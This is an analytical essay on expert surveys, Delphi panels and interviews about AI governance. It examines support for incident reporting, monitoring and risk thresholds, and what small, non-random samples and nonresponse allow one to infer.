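According to the paper, at least 91% of experts thought each measure was technically feasible, and 98% thought incident reporting was. However, the researchers counted everyone who had not chosen "not feasible", which is a much weaker test than asking people whether they thought a measure could be done.

One example is unlearning, a set of techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Between 25% and 30% of respondents, depending on the risk, answered "I don't know" when asked whether it would work, yet all of them count towards the 92% who supposedly found it feasible. In the written comments, experts called these techniques too new and not robust enough.

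"Not feasible" also had a narrow meaning. Respondents were to choose it if the science or technology was too immature for a company to implement the measure robustly, which hardly anyone would say about sending a report. The obstacles that participants raised at the 2023 workshop are legal and commercial, such as the danger that a disclosure becomes evidence in a lawsuit. A respondent could worry a great deal about them without choosing "not feasible".

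### Wanting a measure and expecting it to work

Uuk and colleagues warned against reading the 2024 ratings as further support for the measures that experts endorsed in 2023. They wrote that a respondent who agrees that a measure could reduce a risk does not necessarily support adopting it, because the survey took little account of costs or wider consequences.

A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let *r* be the share of a risk that a measure removes when everyone follows it properly, and *q* the chance that they do. Let *H* be the expected harm without the measure and *c* the cost of having it. Ignoring any benefit from half-hearted compliance, a person who weighs only these things should endorse the measure if

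*q* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

If *H* is 100, *r* is 0.3, *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 20, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, which is less than the cost. Someone with these estimates can honestly say that the measure would effectively reduce the risk and still oppose it. If *q* rose to 1, the benefit would be 30 and the same person would support it. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that *q* was 1 and asked only about *r*.

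They also did not ask how large *r* was. A respondent who expected reporting to remove a tenth of a risk and one who expected it to remove nine tenths could both strongly agree that it was effective, so an agreement share of 91% does not measure how much reporting would reduce the risk. Researchers can get closer to that by asking for probabilities with and without mitigation, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did.

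People can also endorse a measure without expecting it to do much about a particular danger, and registering large training runs with the state seems to be an example. In the 2023 survey, 78% agreed that labs should do it. In 2024, only 46% agreed that it would reduce CBRN risks, 42% that it would protect critical sectors, 34% that it would reduce bias and 32% that it would protect democratic processes. 18% put it in their top ten, about half the share that random picking would produce.

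A person might well hold both views, since registration lets a government know who is building what, which could be useful groundwork for later rules even though it makes no model safer by itself. The comparison can't prove that the change of question caused the drop, because different people answered and few of the 2024 respondents worked in industry. The small number of industry respondents is an unlikely explanation, though, because lab staff were less keen on registration in 2023 than everyone else.

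Incident reporting keeps much more of its support under the new question. Agreement fell from 96% to 91% for two risks and to about 70% for the other two. Ratings across all measures varied widely, and only 16% thought unlearning would help protect democratic processes, the lowest rating. Ranking first here is therefore more informative than scoring high in 2023, when respondents endorsed almost everything.

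### What should happen when a model crosses a line

Experts want incident reports and expect them to work under good conditions, but that leaves open what a company should report. One possible answer is to set thresholds, such as requiring a company to tell a regulator whenever a model passes a certain test of its ability to help make weapons. The company then has less room to decide for itself what counts as serious, and the report can come before anything has gone wrong.

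Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford wrote 98 statements under 13 questions for their study of thresholds. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. After the researchers extended the deadline three times, 166 of the 379 people invited (43.8%) had taken part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. The respondents were more balanced across sectors than those in the two earlier surveys. Of those who gave their sector, about a quarter worked in academia, another quarter in the public sector, and just over a fifth each in the private sector and civil society.

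The statements distinguished several kinds of line. A training compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and which safeguards would be adequate for that. A red line marks capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and a risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For the first three, respondents rated whether a company whose model crossed the line should notify particular recipients. The figures are mean agreement on the scale from −2 to 2:

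| Line crossed | Notify the company's own board | Notify an independent public body | Notify the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| Capability threshold | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Training compute threshold | No such statement | 0.79 | 0.65 |

A separate statement said that companies should make it public if their systems exceeded any threshold at all. It had a mean of 0.81.

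What a company reports seems to matter more to these experts than who receives the report. Support for telling the government is 0.61 points higher for a red line than for a compute threshold, while replacing the government with an independent body never raises support by more than 0.14 points. The experts preferred independent bodies in all three rows, but this preference is hard to interpret. The statements' examples were the EU AI Office (part of the European Commission), the US Federal Trade Commission and AI safety institutes (most of which belonged to governments). Respondents may have trusted a specialist agency more than "the government" in general.

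Private-sector respondents were less supportive of telling an independent body that a model had exceeded a capability threshold, with a mean of 0.50 against 1.33 for everyone else. Both groups appear to be very small. All five reported private-sector means are multiples of 1/12, and the means for the others are multiples of 1/33, as one would expect if the researchers had compared 12 people with 33. The paper does not explain why the comparison would include only 12 private-sector respondents when about 25 people had said that they worked in the private sector.

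### Where the experts were divided

In their summary, Schuett and colleagues contrast broad agreement on disclosing breaches with division over much of the rest. Respondents were indeed divided over compute thresholds. The statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute had a mean of only 0.28 and the widest spread of answers in the survey. Supporters favour such thresholds because anyone with the records can count operations, even before a model exists. Critics reply that the amount of computation is a poor indicator of danger, and that more efficient training lets companies build capable models below the threshold. Most respondents took a middle position. They agreed that compute should not be the only basis for judging a risk unacceptable (1.20), and agreed more weakly that it could be used to pick out systems for closer inspection (0.68). The private-sector group leaned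 against using it to select systems for inspection (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79).

Respondents were mostly unsure, rather than divided, about how many tiers of compute thresholds there should be. They rejected a single threshold (−0.53) but only slightly favoured having at least two (0.24). On the statement about having at least two, 24% chose the neutral answer and 14% said they didn't know. A policymaker could reasonably leave the number of tiers open until there is evidence about it. Respondents were more definite about capability thresholds, and supported having several tiers (0.90).

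The summary also says that, apart from disclosure, experts did not agree on what companies should do after a breach, but the ratings show more agreement. Respondents gave a mean rating of 1.49 to examining a system further before deployment if it exceeded a risk threshold, 1.27 to pausing when a model crossed a red line, and 1.23 to adding safeguards at a capability threshold. All three ratings were higher than the 0.81 for public disclosure. Pausing was rated lower, at 0.83, where a model had exceeded a capability threshold and the company could find no adequate safeguards.

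The experts' main difficulty was with automatic consequences. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that, because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule such as a ban on deployment (mean 0.00). They agreed that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), so they could favour adding safeguards without knowing which ones to add.

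Uncertainty about measurement also affects disclosure, because a company can only report a breach it has detected. Respondents agreed that current model evaluations (1.21) and methods of estimating risk (1.23) were too weak to make thresholds easy to apply. They also suspected that companies would play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold (1.56). Without such verification, a duty to disclose breaches would reward companies for checking less carefully. Respondents also wanted companies to keep checking after release, though this had a lower mean (1.04) than checking before deployment (1.46) or at regular intervals (1.41).

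### Fewer answers towards the end, and a public consultation

All the questions were optional, and many people stopped partway through. About 160 rated the statements in the first question, on the qualities that thresholds should have. By the fifth, on who should set them, about 127 were left, and between 112 and 114 rated those in the last. (The paper's own count of who finished is slightly off: it lists 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who did not, which makes 171 instead of 166.)

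The statements about notification came late in the survey, after some participants had dropped out, so the means in the table above rest on 115 or 116 answers. That is about 31% of the people invited, well below the headline response rate of 43.8%. This would bias the results little if people left because they were busy, but some may have left because they disliked the premise. The researchers never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledged that this may have implied that they were. Four participants complained that the fixed answers did not suit people who rejected the survey's assumptions. If such people were more likely to drop out, the later questions would overstate the full group's support for acting on thresholds.

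The researchers also ran a public consultation on the OECD's website from 26 July to 1 October 2024, partly to catch views that the statements had missed. It had six open questions and drew 45 participants. The OECD advertised it through a blog post, email and LinkedIn. Anyone could answer, but the participants were not typical of the general public. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Sara Hooker, whose critique of compute thresholds was among the papers that participants recommended most often.

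The answers on compute resembled those in the survey. Twenty-five participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 19 valued it as an early indication of what a model could do. Twenty-six said compute thresholds should be used only alongside other kinds of threshold, while three thought they were enough by themselves.

Participants were also asked an open question about what requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold. The most common suggestion was continuous monitoring with testing, made by 15 of the 45 participants, followed by accountability and liability requirements, made by 13. Participants had to think of monitoring themselves, so this result is not directly comparable with the 98% who endorsed it in 2023. The other 30 did not necessarily oppose monitoring, because they were not asked about it specifically.

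## Panels with several rounds, and interviews

GovAI's 2023 survey and the later surveys on effectiveness and thresholds collected each person's ratings only once. Someone who misread a statement had no chance to notice, and the researchers could not ask what would have changed a respondent's mind. Delphi studies address this by surveying the same experts again, and interviews do so by letting the researcher ask follow-up questions. But both methods also give researchers more ways to influence the answers, or the summary of them, than a single questionnaire does.

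### How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Before the first round, the researchers write the items and set the level of agreement that counts as consensus (the consensus threshold). The experts then answer separately. Because they don't know whose answer is whose, a junior researcher has less reason to defer to a famous one.

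Next, the researchers show everyone the distribution of the group's answers, often with a summary of the reasons people gave. Some researchers also remind each expert of their earlier answer. The experts then rate the items again, and can change their ratings if they had misunderstood an item or find another expert's argument convincing.

Researchers may stop after a number of rounds fixed in advance, once enough experts agree, or when the answers stop changing between rounds. Only the last stopping rule tests whether opinion has settled. Experts who reach consensus in one round might have disagreed again in another.

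The choice of threshold can decide the result. In an invented example, eight of 20 experts strongly agree with a statement, seven somewhat agree, three are neutral and two somewhat disagree. The 75% who agree would meet a 70% threshold for consensus but not an 80% one. If the two who disagree leave before the second round and nobody else changes their answer, agreement rises to 83% and meets both thresholds.

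| Definition of consensus | First round (20 people) | Second round (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% agree | Yes (75%) | Yes (83%) |
| At least 80% agree | No (75%) | Yes (83%) |
| At least 90% are within one step of the median | Yes (90%) | Yes (100%) |
| More than half choose the same answer | No (40%) | No (44%) |

Researchers should choose their definition of consensus before seeing the first-round answers. Otherwise, they could report either consensus or its absence, depending on the definition they chose. Under the 80% definition, the panel also reaches consensus in the second round even though nobody changed their mind.

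### What reviews of Delphi studies found

Delphi studies are common in health research, where doctors use them to agree on things like treatment guidelines. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) examined 287 such studies published between 2018 and 2021. Only 36% stated that the researchers had defined consensus in advance. Another 3% had defined it afterwards, and 61% did not make the timing clear. Some of that 61% may have defined it in advance without saying so. But the review covered only papers that gave a definition at all, and it had already excluded 194 papers because it was unclear either how they determined consensus or whether they were Delphi studies.

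The definitions varied widely. Most studies (81%) used a percentage of agreement, but the threshold ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. Some counted only people who chose one particular answer, while others combined two neighbouring answers, which makes the same percentage much easier to reach.

*Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which compares earlier reviews, shows a similar lack of agreement. About 89% of the studies in one review defined consensus in advance, compared with 43% to 47% in three others. One review found 11 different statistical definitions, and another found thresholds as low as 20%. At that threshold, researchers could report consensus on a statement that four fifths of the panel did not support. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of consensus without knowing how the study defined it.

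Schifano and Niederberger's review describes work by Barrios and colleagues, who found that participants were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback between rounds showed agreement above 75%. Some may have reasonably concluded that so many colleagues were probably right. Others may have gone along with the majority, perhaps to end the study. The ratings look the same in both cases, so researchers need people's written reasons to tell them apart, but 62% of the studies in the review did not report how they had analysed the written answers.

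Dropout can also create agreement, as in the example above. The median panel had 31 people in the first round and 26 in the last. Gargon and colleagues, whom Schifano and Niederberger cite, suspect that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. Few studies record why people left, so this is hard to test. An easy partial remedy is to invite everyone back to each round, even if they missed the previous one. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, 61% of people responded under that policy, compared with 46% when the researchers invited only those who had answered the round before.

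### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

Some Delphi studies do not aim for consensus. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for questions that have no single correct answer. It is meant to bring out the full range of options and the reasons people disagree about them. Researchers who use it are therefore looking for lasting disagreements, among other things, even though the same disagreements may disappoint researchers trying to write a treatment guideline.

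Ojanen and colleagues used this method to study European AI governance in two rounds between April and June 2024, and published the results in December 2025. The first round drew 22 responses and the second drew 19. Only 12 people answered both, for a total of 29 experts. They came mainly from universities, think tanks, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

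The researchers measured agreement by adding the shares of the two neighbouring answers that the most people chose. A total of 80% counted as high consensus, 70% as medium and 60% as low. This rule can make a panel look more united than it was. In one item, panellists rated how likely governments were to severely restrict larger AI models on safety grounds within a few years. Forty-one percent said "unlikely" and 41% were neutral, so the item counts as high consensus on "neutral to unlikely", even though half of the people in that consensus were neutral.

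With so few respondents, one person's answer can also change the consensus category. Eighty percent of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself, which the researchers classed as high consensus. The published percentages fit 16 people out of 20, and if one of the 16 had chosen the neutral answer, the consensus would have been medium. On whether the EU should proactively regulate computing power and chips, 58% agreed, which the researchers classed as no consensus. One more supporter would have made it low consensus.

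The strongest positive result concerned enforcement. When asked what would keep the EU's AI rules useful as the technology changes, 84% rated sufficient resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities as important, and 12 of 18 people rated them very important. Only 61% rated a technology-neutral definition of AI as important, though legislators often present this as the way to stop a law from going out of date. The panel did not rate incident reporting, but the result on resources is relevant to it because a duty to report achieves little if the authority has no staff to read the reports.

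When asked whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of frontier AI, the experts gave a median answer of "disagree", but their answers were spread across the scale. One respondent thought that talk of safety was partly reductive but also the framework that could make cooperation possible, a view that could justify almost any answer on the scale. The experts also disagreed about whether companies would apply EU rules worldwide, and about the value of a new international scientific body for AI, which produced the widest spread of answers in the second round.

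Comments helped the researchers catch mistakes in their own questionnaire. One first-round question was meant to have people rate five goals separately, but some ranked them instead, so the researchers left it out of their main results. Other respondents said that the ranking questions were hard to answer, and the second round had none. Comments also revealed conditions that a ranking can't show. Citizen participation came last when the experts ranked five aspects of AI governance, although several praised it in their comments. One wrote that participation matters but that governments first need to set up processes for it to feed into.

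However, the study cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. The second round mostly asked new questions, and the researchers gave the panel only the general findings of the first round. They also let in new experts, who had no earlier answers to revise. This design suits a search for different opinions, but it is closer to two linked surveys than to a classic Delphi study.

### A three-round panel of 272 experts

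*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, led by researchers at MIT and published in June 2026, followed the classic procedure more closely. The researchers collected the experts' first answers in September 2025 and their revised answers in October and November. After each of the first two rounds, they showed the experts charts of the group's ratings, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments.

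The panel's members came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Some members had accepted an invitation, and others had signed up through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, out of 24 categories ranging from fraud to environmental harm, so the number of raters per category varied from 34 to 163. They estimated how severe each risk was and judged how much responsibility seven kinds of actor had for addressing it, on a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

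Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had medians of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Several experts argued that developers can prevent harm at the source, whereas the people affected have little power to do so.

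These ratings support placing duties on developers, but they don't show which duties, because the experts did not rate incident reporting or any other specific measure. The paper's calls for regulation, insurance, transparency and monitoring are the researchers' conclusions about what should follow from the ratings.

The comments also show that experts understood "responsible" differently. One expert, who kept rating governance actors as only minimally responsible, compared them to judges, who hold criminals to account but are not responsible for the crimes. On this view, a regulator's job is to make others deal with a risk. Someone else could agree and still give regulators a 5 because that job is so important. The researchers had defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. They later listed this as a limitation.

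Another expert rated the companies that deploy AI as primarily responsible for cyberattacks and weapons, because they run the networks and respond to incidents. If deployers see an attack first, the attack may go unreported under a rule that binds only the model's developer.

For consensus on ratings of responsibility and vulnerability, the researchers required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median. They also required more than 60% of experts to choose the median itself, according to the methods section, or more than 50%, according to a supplement. Some figure captions mention only the 90% condition. An item on which 55% chose the median could therefore count as consensus under the supplement's definition but not under the one in the methods section.

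The experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the test for consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The test's second condition probably exaggerates this gap, though the panel may still have been surer about the extremes. When the median is 5, the highest possible rating, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the item nearly passes automatically. But the median can be 3 even if far fewer than half of the experts chose 3.

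#### Did the experts change their minds?

The paper gives no overall figure for how far answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the final agreement already existed in September or grew as the experts saw one another's ratings. Others may be able to calculate the figure from the data the researchers have published.

A few comments describe individual changes. One person raised the rating for general-purpose developers from "highly" to "primarily" responsible, reasoning that developers' design decisions come before everybody else's. Another thought the group's low vulnerability ratings underestimated the danger and moved further from the majority by raising some of their own. The researchers chose these comments for being clear and informative, so the comments are weak evidence of how often people conformed.

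The questionnaire may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers. In later rounds, the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment in which experts revised their judgements less often when they could see what they had said before. A stable answer in November could therefore reflect a firm opinion or a reluctance to go through a long form again.

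Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good rate for such a demanding survey, and the prospect of co-authorship may have helped, since many of the panel are named on the paper. It is hard to judge how the loss of the other 58 affected the results because the paper does not compare their first answers with those of the people who stayed.

#### How others use the ratings

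In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared the panel's ratings with 684 US federal documents on AI. They found that finance and healthcare received relatively little attention in the documents, even though the experts had rated both as highly vulnerable. They warn that this doesn't prove a gap in regulation, because general laws that don't mention AI may already cover those sectors.

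Their comparison also shows that reusing a panel's ratings can easily hide doubts about them. The original researchers left ratings on the welfare of AI systems out of their main figures because comments showed that experts had understood the questions differently. Hung and colleagues included these ratings in their main index, although they also checked the results without them. The index has a single vulnerability score for each combination of sector and risk, so it treats scores the same whether the experts agreed or were divided.

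### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and were about AI systems that help to develop better AI systems. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were at universities. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

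The researchers invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. They found some through publications and workshops on related topics, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which is a sensible way to avoid recruiting only like-minded people through recommendations.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make the other risks worse, because if AI speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities of every kind arrive sooner and governments have less time to react. Most of the interviewees had worked on the subject or knew someone who had, so the figure cannot be generalized to all AI researchers. The interviewer had also mentioned a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and the idea of an "intelligence explosion",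 before asking how worried the interviewees were.

The participants agreed about the risk but not about what anyone should do about it. They were divided when the interviewer asked about "red lines", here meaning any limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. One problem is that a limit precise enough to measure may no longer capture the danger. For example, a government could draw the line at an AI system that completes a week-long programming project alone. Inspectors could test for that, but a system might complete the project without being able to improve itself, or fail and still speed up research a great deal.

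Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Some also worried that a limit could come too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. Respondents to the thresholds survey had already doubted current tests. The interviews suggest that better tests might not be enough, because people also disagree about what to test for.

Some of those who were sceptical of red lines preferred transparency. One said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines", explaining that this would let people make informed decisions as the technology developed. The most common suggestions were to require companies to report their progress in automating AI research, to let outsiders see more of how companies use their models internally, and to keep meaningful human oversight.

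Through the reporting discussed in the interviews, a government would learn, before anything had gone wrong, what a company's systems can do. That differs from the incident reporting that 96% of respondents supported in 2023. The monitoring also differs, because outsiders would watch the company. The interviews therefore support openness about AI development more directly than they support incident reporting.

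It is also unclear how many participants held this view. According to the paper's abstract, "almost all" favoured measures based on transparency, but only five people in its results clearly preferred them to red lines. Both statements could be true, since a person can favour transparency without preferring it to red lines. The standard questions covered red lines directly, but transparency only as part of a general question about ways to reduce the risks. That five people raised the idea, often unprompted, suggests real interest, but we can infer little from it about the other 20.

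The abstract and the results also give different figures for internal use. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly to themselves. In the results, 10 of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, six thought it would depend on the circumstances, and four expected a public release. The higher number may include people who expected some restriction but not complete secrecy. The difference matters for designing reporting rules because a rule that applies only to released products would miss models that never leave the company.

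These discrepancies show how much depends on coding, the step in which researchers sort what people said into categories. Field developed the themes alone. For the charts of participants' positions, the researchers had an AI model, Claude, classify each person's view from the transcript, with "unsure" as an option. They did not measure whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way. Field and colleagues let participants review their quotations, which protects against misquotation but not against putting someone in the wrong category.

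A second reader could settle most of these questions by reading the transcripts. But the researchers had promised to delete even the anonymised versions once the research was complete, to protect participants. That promise may well have helped company employees speak freely, but after the deletion nobody will be able to check how many of them favoured transparency.

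## What sample size and response rate allow one to infer

The 98% agreement on monitoring in the 2023 survey comes from 50 of 51 respondents. These respondents may not represent experts in general, because the researchers chose 92 people from a larger field and 41 of them did not answer. Statisticians have a standard method for generalizing from a sample to a larger field, but it works only for random samples. Simple arithmetic shows how much the 41 missing answers could have changed each result, and some of the survey's results hold up better than others.

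### An interval for 50 out of 51

Suppose the 51 respondents were drawn at random from a very large population of experts. The sample could easily show more support for monitoring than exists in the population. If 92% of the population supported monitoring, about one in 13 such samples would contain 50 or more supporters.

An exact 95% confidence interval contains every value of *p* under which the observed result would not be too surprising. "Too surprising" here means having a chance below 2.5% in either direction. At the lower end of the interval, 50 or more supporters would turn up exactly 2.5% of the time:

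*p*⁵¹ + 51 × *p*⁵⁰ × (1 − *p*) = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.896.

The first term is the chance that all 51 people agree. The second is the chance that exactly 50 do, and it is multiplied by 51 because any of the 51 could be the exception. At the upper end, 50 or fewer supporters would turn up 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*⁵¹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.9995.

The interval for monitoring therefore runs from about 90% to just under 100%. For incident reporting, where 49 of 51 agreed, the same method gives 86.5% to 99.5%. The usual approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails this close to 100%. For monitoring, it gives 94.2% to 101.8%, with an upper limit above the possible maximum.

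The "95%" means that if researchers repeatedly drew random samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. This requires a random sample, a response from everyone drawn, and answers that are independent of one another. Independence is doubtful for experts who share employers and read the same papers.

### Chosen experts and repeated samples

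In a probability sample, researchers select people at random from a sampling frame, a list that covers all or almost all of the population (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). Schuett and colleagues had no such list and picked people by judgement. Most experts outside their 92 had no chance of an invitation, and the chance the others had is unknown. There is therefore no series of random samples for the "95%" to refer to, and if the same seven researchers ran the exercise again, they would presumably invite much the same people.

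Survey-research bodies have warned about this for years. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists what pollsters should publish with their results, including estimates of sampling error for probability samples. In slides for AAPOR's 2026 conference, the pollster Gary Langer quoted the association's view that giving a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading" (Langer, 2026). The 2023 survey was not strictly opt-in, since only invited people could take part, but it did not use a probability sample either.

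The association's nonbinding guidance on samples of this kind, AAPOR (2016), lists several ways to measure precision, including Bayesian credible intervals and even the ordinary formula for a simple random sample, and encourages researchers to pick one that suits their design. All of them require some assumption about how the people in the sample relate to the people outside it. In *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012), AAPOR had already urged caution about credible intervals in online polls. Pollsters can compare an online panel with the census by age, sex and region, but there is no census of AI governance experts. An adequate model would have to describe how seven researchers decide which of their colleagues count as leading.

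Schuett and colleagues nevertheless drew 95% confidence intervals around the mean of every statement. For monitoring, the interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 1.9. These intervals are a useful reminder of how far a few different answers would move the mean, but they do not give a range for the views of experts who were not asked.

### If the 92 invitees are the whole population

The researchers thought that their 92 invitees included many of the field's leading experts, so one could treat those 92 people as the whole population of interest. That would leave no sampling error, because the researchers invited all of them. The only unknown would be how the 41 who did not respond would have answered.

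If the 41 were missing purely by chance, the 51 respondents would be a random sample of the 92, and the calculation would resemble the earlier one but with a finite population. The 95% interval would run from 85 to 91 supporters, or 92% to 99%. It would be narrower than the first interval because the researchers heard from more than half of the population.

People do not skip surveys by lottery, though. Some of the 41 were probably busy, but others may have found the statements naive or disliked the idea of telling AI companies what to do. The safest calculation assumes nothing about them. If none of the 41 supported monitoring, the true share would be 50 ÷ 92 = 54%. If all of them did, it would be 91 ÷ 92 = 99%. In general, if a share *r* of the missing people agree, the share among all 92 is

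(50 + 41 × *r*) ÷ 92.

If 70% of nonrespondents agreed, compared with 98% of respondents, overall support would be about 86%. It would fall below 75% only if fewer than about 46% of nonrespondents agreed.

The same calculation is less reassuring for other statements:

| What labs should do | Agreed, of those who answered | Lowest possible share of the 92 | Highest possible share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
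| Monitor deployed systems and their uses | 50 of 51 | 54% | 99% |
| Report accidents and near misses | 49 of 51 | 53% | 98% |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 40 of 51 | 43% | 88% |
| Notify state actors before deployment | 37 of 51 | 40% | 85% |
| Share information about security threats with each other | 35 of 38 | 38% | 97% |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 16 of 38 | 17% | 76% |

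A majority of the 92 invitees certainly supported monitoring and incident reporting, even if everyone who did not rate those statements disagreed with them. The same holds for 14 more of the 50 statements. For the other 34, a majority is likely at best. For example, 92% of those who rated the statement on sharing security information agreed with it, but it was optional and 54 of the 92 invitees did not rate it. From the answers alone, support among all invitees could be as low as 38%.

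Hardly anyone would believe the lowest figures, because an expert who ignores an email about AI safety may well still want companies to monitor their own products. But this judgment comes from knowledge of the field, not from the survey, so readers who know the field less well can reasonably accept a wider range of estimates.

### Why the response rate does not measure the bias

The 2023 survey's response rate of 55% sounds reassuring next to the 10% or 20% that is common in surveys of AI researchers. But the rate is only half of what determines nonresponse bias:

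bias = share who did not answer × (agreement among respondents − agreement among nonrespondents).

If 70% of the 41 nonrespondents agreed, the bias in the monitoring result would be 0.446 × (98 − 70), or about 12.5 percentage points. In a survey with a 15% response rate but only a five-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents, the bias would be 0.85 × 5, or about four points. The second survey would be much more accurate despite its lower response rate. A high response rate limits how large the bias can be, but the size of the gap depends on why people did not respond.

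Evidence from surveys of the American public supports this. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* compared several kinds of survey with known benchmarks on 50 measures. Response rates had dropped substantially since an earlier comparison, yet probability samples, interviewed by telephone or online, were still the most accurate, and opt-in panels were the least accurate. How researchers recruited respondents evidently mattered a great deal. The study can't show how large the bias is among AI experts, because nobody has a benchmark for what all experts think about incident reporting.

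Without a benchmark, researchers can still report how large the error might be. Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that election pollsters should stop publishing only the margin of sampling error. They propose a total margin of error, based on the largest possible mean squared error (sampling variance plus squared bias). For the 92 invitees, there is no sampling variance, and the estimate of 98% could be too high by as much as 98 − 54 = 44 points. The usual shortcut gives a margin of only four points, but it does not account for nonresponse.

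The researchers could have narrowed that margin with little effort. Suppose they had telephoned ten of the 41 nonrespondents, chosen at random, and all ten supported monitoring. It would then be unlikely (a chance below 5%) that more than nine of the 41 withheld support, and the lower limit on support among all 92 would rise from 54% to 89%. Some of the ten would no doubt have declined again, which would weaken the result, but even six or seven answers would have been more useful than another reminder email to everybody.

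Schuett and colleagues could also have compared respondents and invitees by sector, seniority or type of organisation, without asking either group more questions. They acknowledge that self-selection may have made the respondents less representative of the people they invited, but report no such comparison. Uuk and colleagues' 2024 paper allows this comparison for industry experts.

### Small groups

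Inference is harder when researchers divide a sample of 51 people by employer, because each group is smaller. Suppose that all 13 members of a group, drawn at random from a wider population, agree with a statement. If a share *d* of that population did not agree, the chance of unanimity would be (1 − *d*)¹³, which falls to 5% when *d* is about 21%. Unanimous agreement among 13 people is therefore compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, with one in five people in the wider population not agreeing.

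The figure rises to 24% with 11 people, the number that the paper's tables give for academia and for civil society. Respondents in both groups were unanimous in supporting monitoring. Each group's mean of 1.82, together with the published standard error of 0.12, is possible only if nine people strongly agreed and two somewhat agreed. Even so, a sizeable minority of their colleagues could hold a different view.

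Small groups can also hide disagreement between sectors. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any of the 50 statements. Because 50 tests at the 5% level would be expected to produce two or three false positives, they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. If it covered all 50 statements, the clearest difference had to reach a *p*-value of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only once in a thousand times.

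This is a demanding test. If all 11 academics agreed with a statement, at least 15 of the 25 lab employees would have to withhold agreement for a simple comparison of the two groups to pass it. Even if 14 lab employees withheld agreement, a majority, the difference would not be significant. The lack of significant results is therefore very weak evidence that the sectors agree.

### Counting one person 45 times

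The researchers did find a significant difference when they compared sectors across all statements at once. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every value in one group with every value in the other. The statistic *U* is the number of pairs in which the first group's value is higher, with ties counting as half.

If the test had compared one average per person, *U* could not have exceeded 325, the number of possible pairs between 25 lab employees and 13 academics (25 × 13). The published value is 325,295, so the researchers must have entered every rating separately, as though each came from a different person.

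Ratings from one person are not independent. Someone who is generous with "strongly agree" will be generous on statement after statement, so the fortieth rating from that person adds much less information than a first rating from someone new. A standard formula estimates the loss. With *m* ratings per person and a correlation of *ρ* between any two ratings by the same person, the number of ratings has to be divided by

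1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

Respondents gave about 45 ratings each. The paper does not report the correlation between ratings by the same person, but if it were 0.2, the divisor would be 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8, and the 2,285 ratings would carry about as much information as 233 independent ones. If each respondent gave the same rating to every statement (*ρ* = 1), the ratings would be worth only 51 independent ones. Treating all 2,285 as independent will therefore make differences appear significant far too often. The researchers could have avoided this by averaging each person's ratings on the 30 compulsory statements and comparing the averages.

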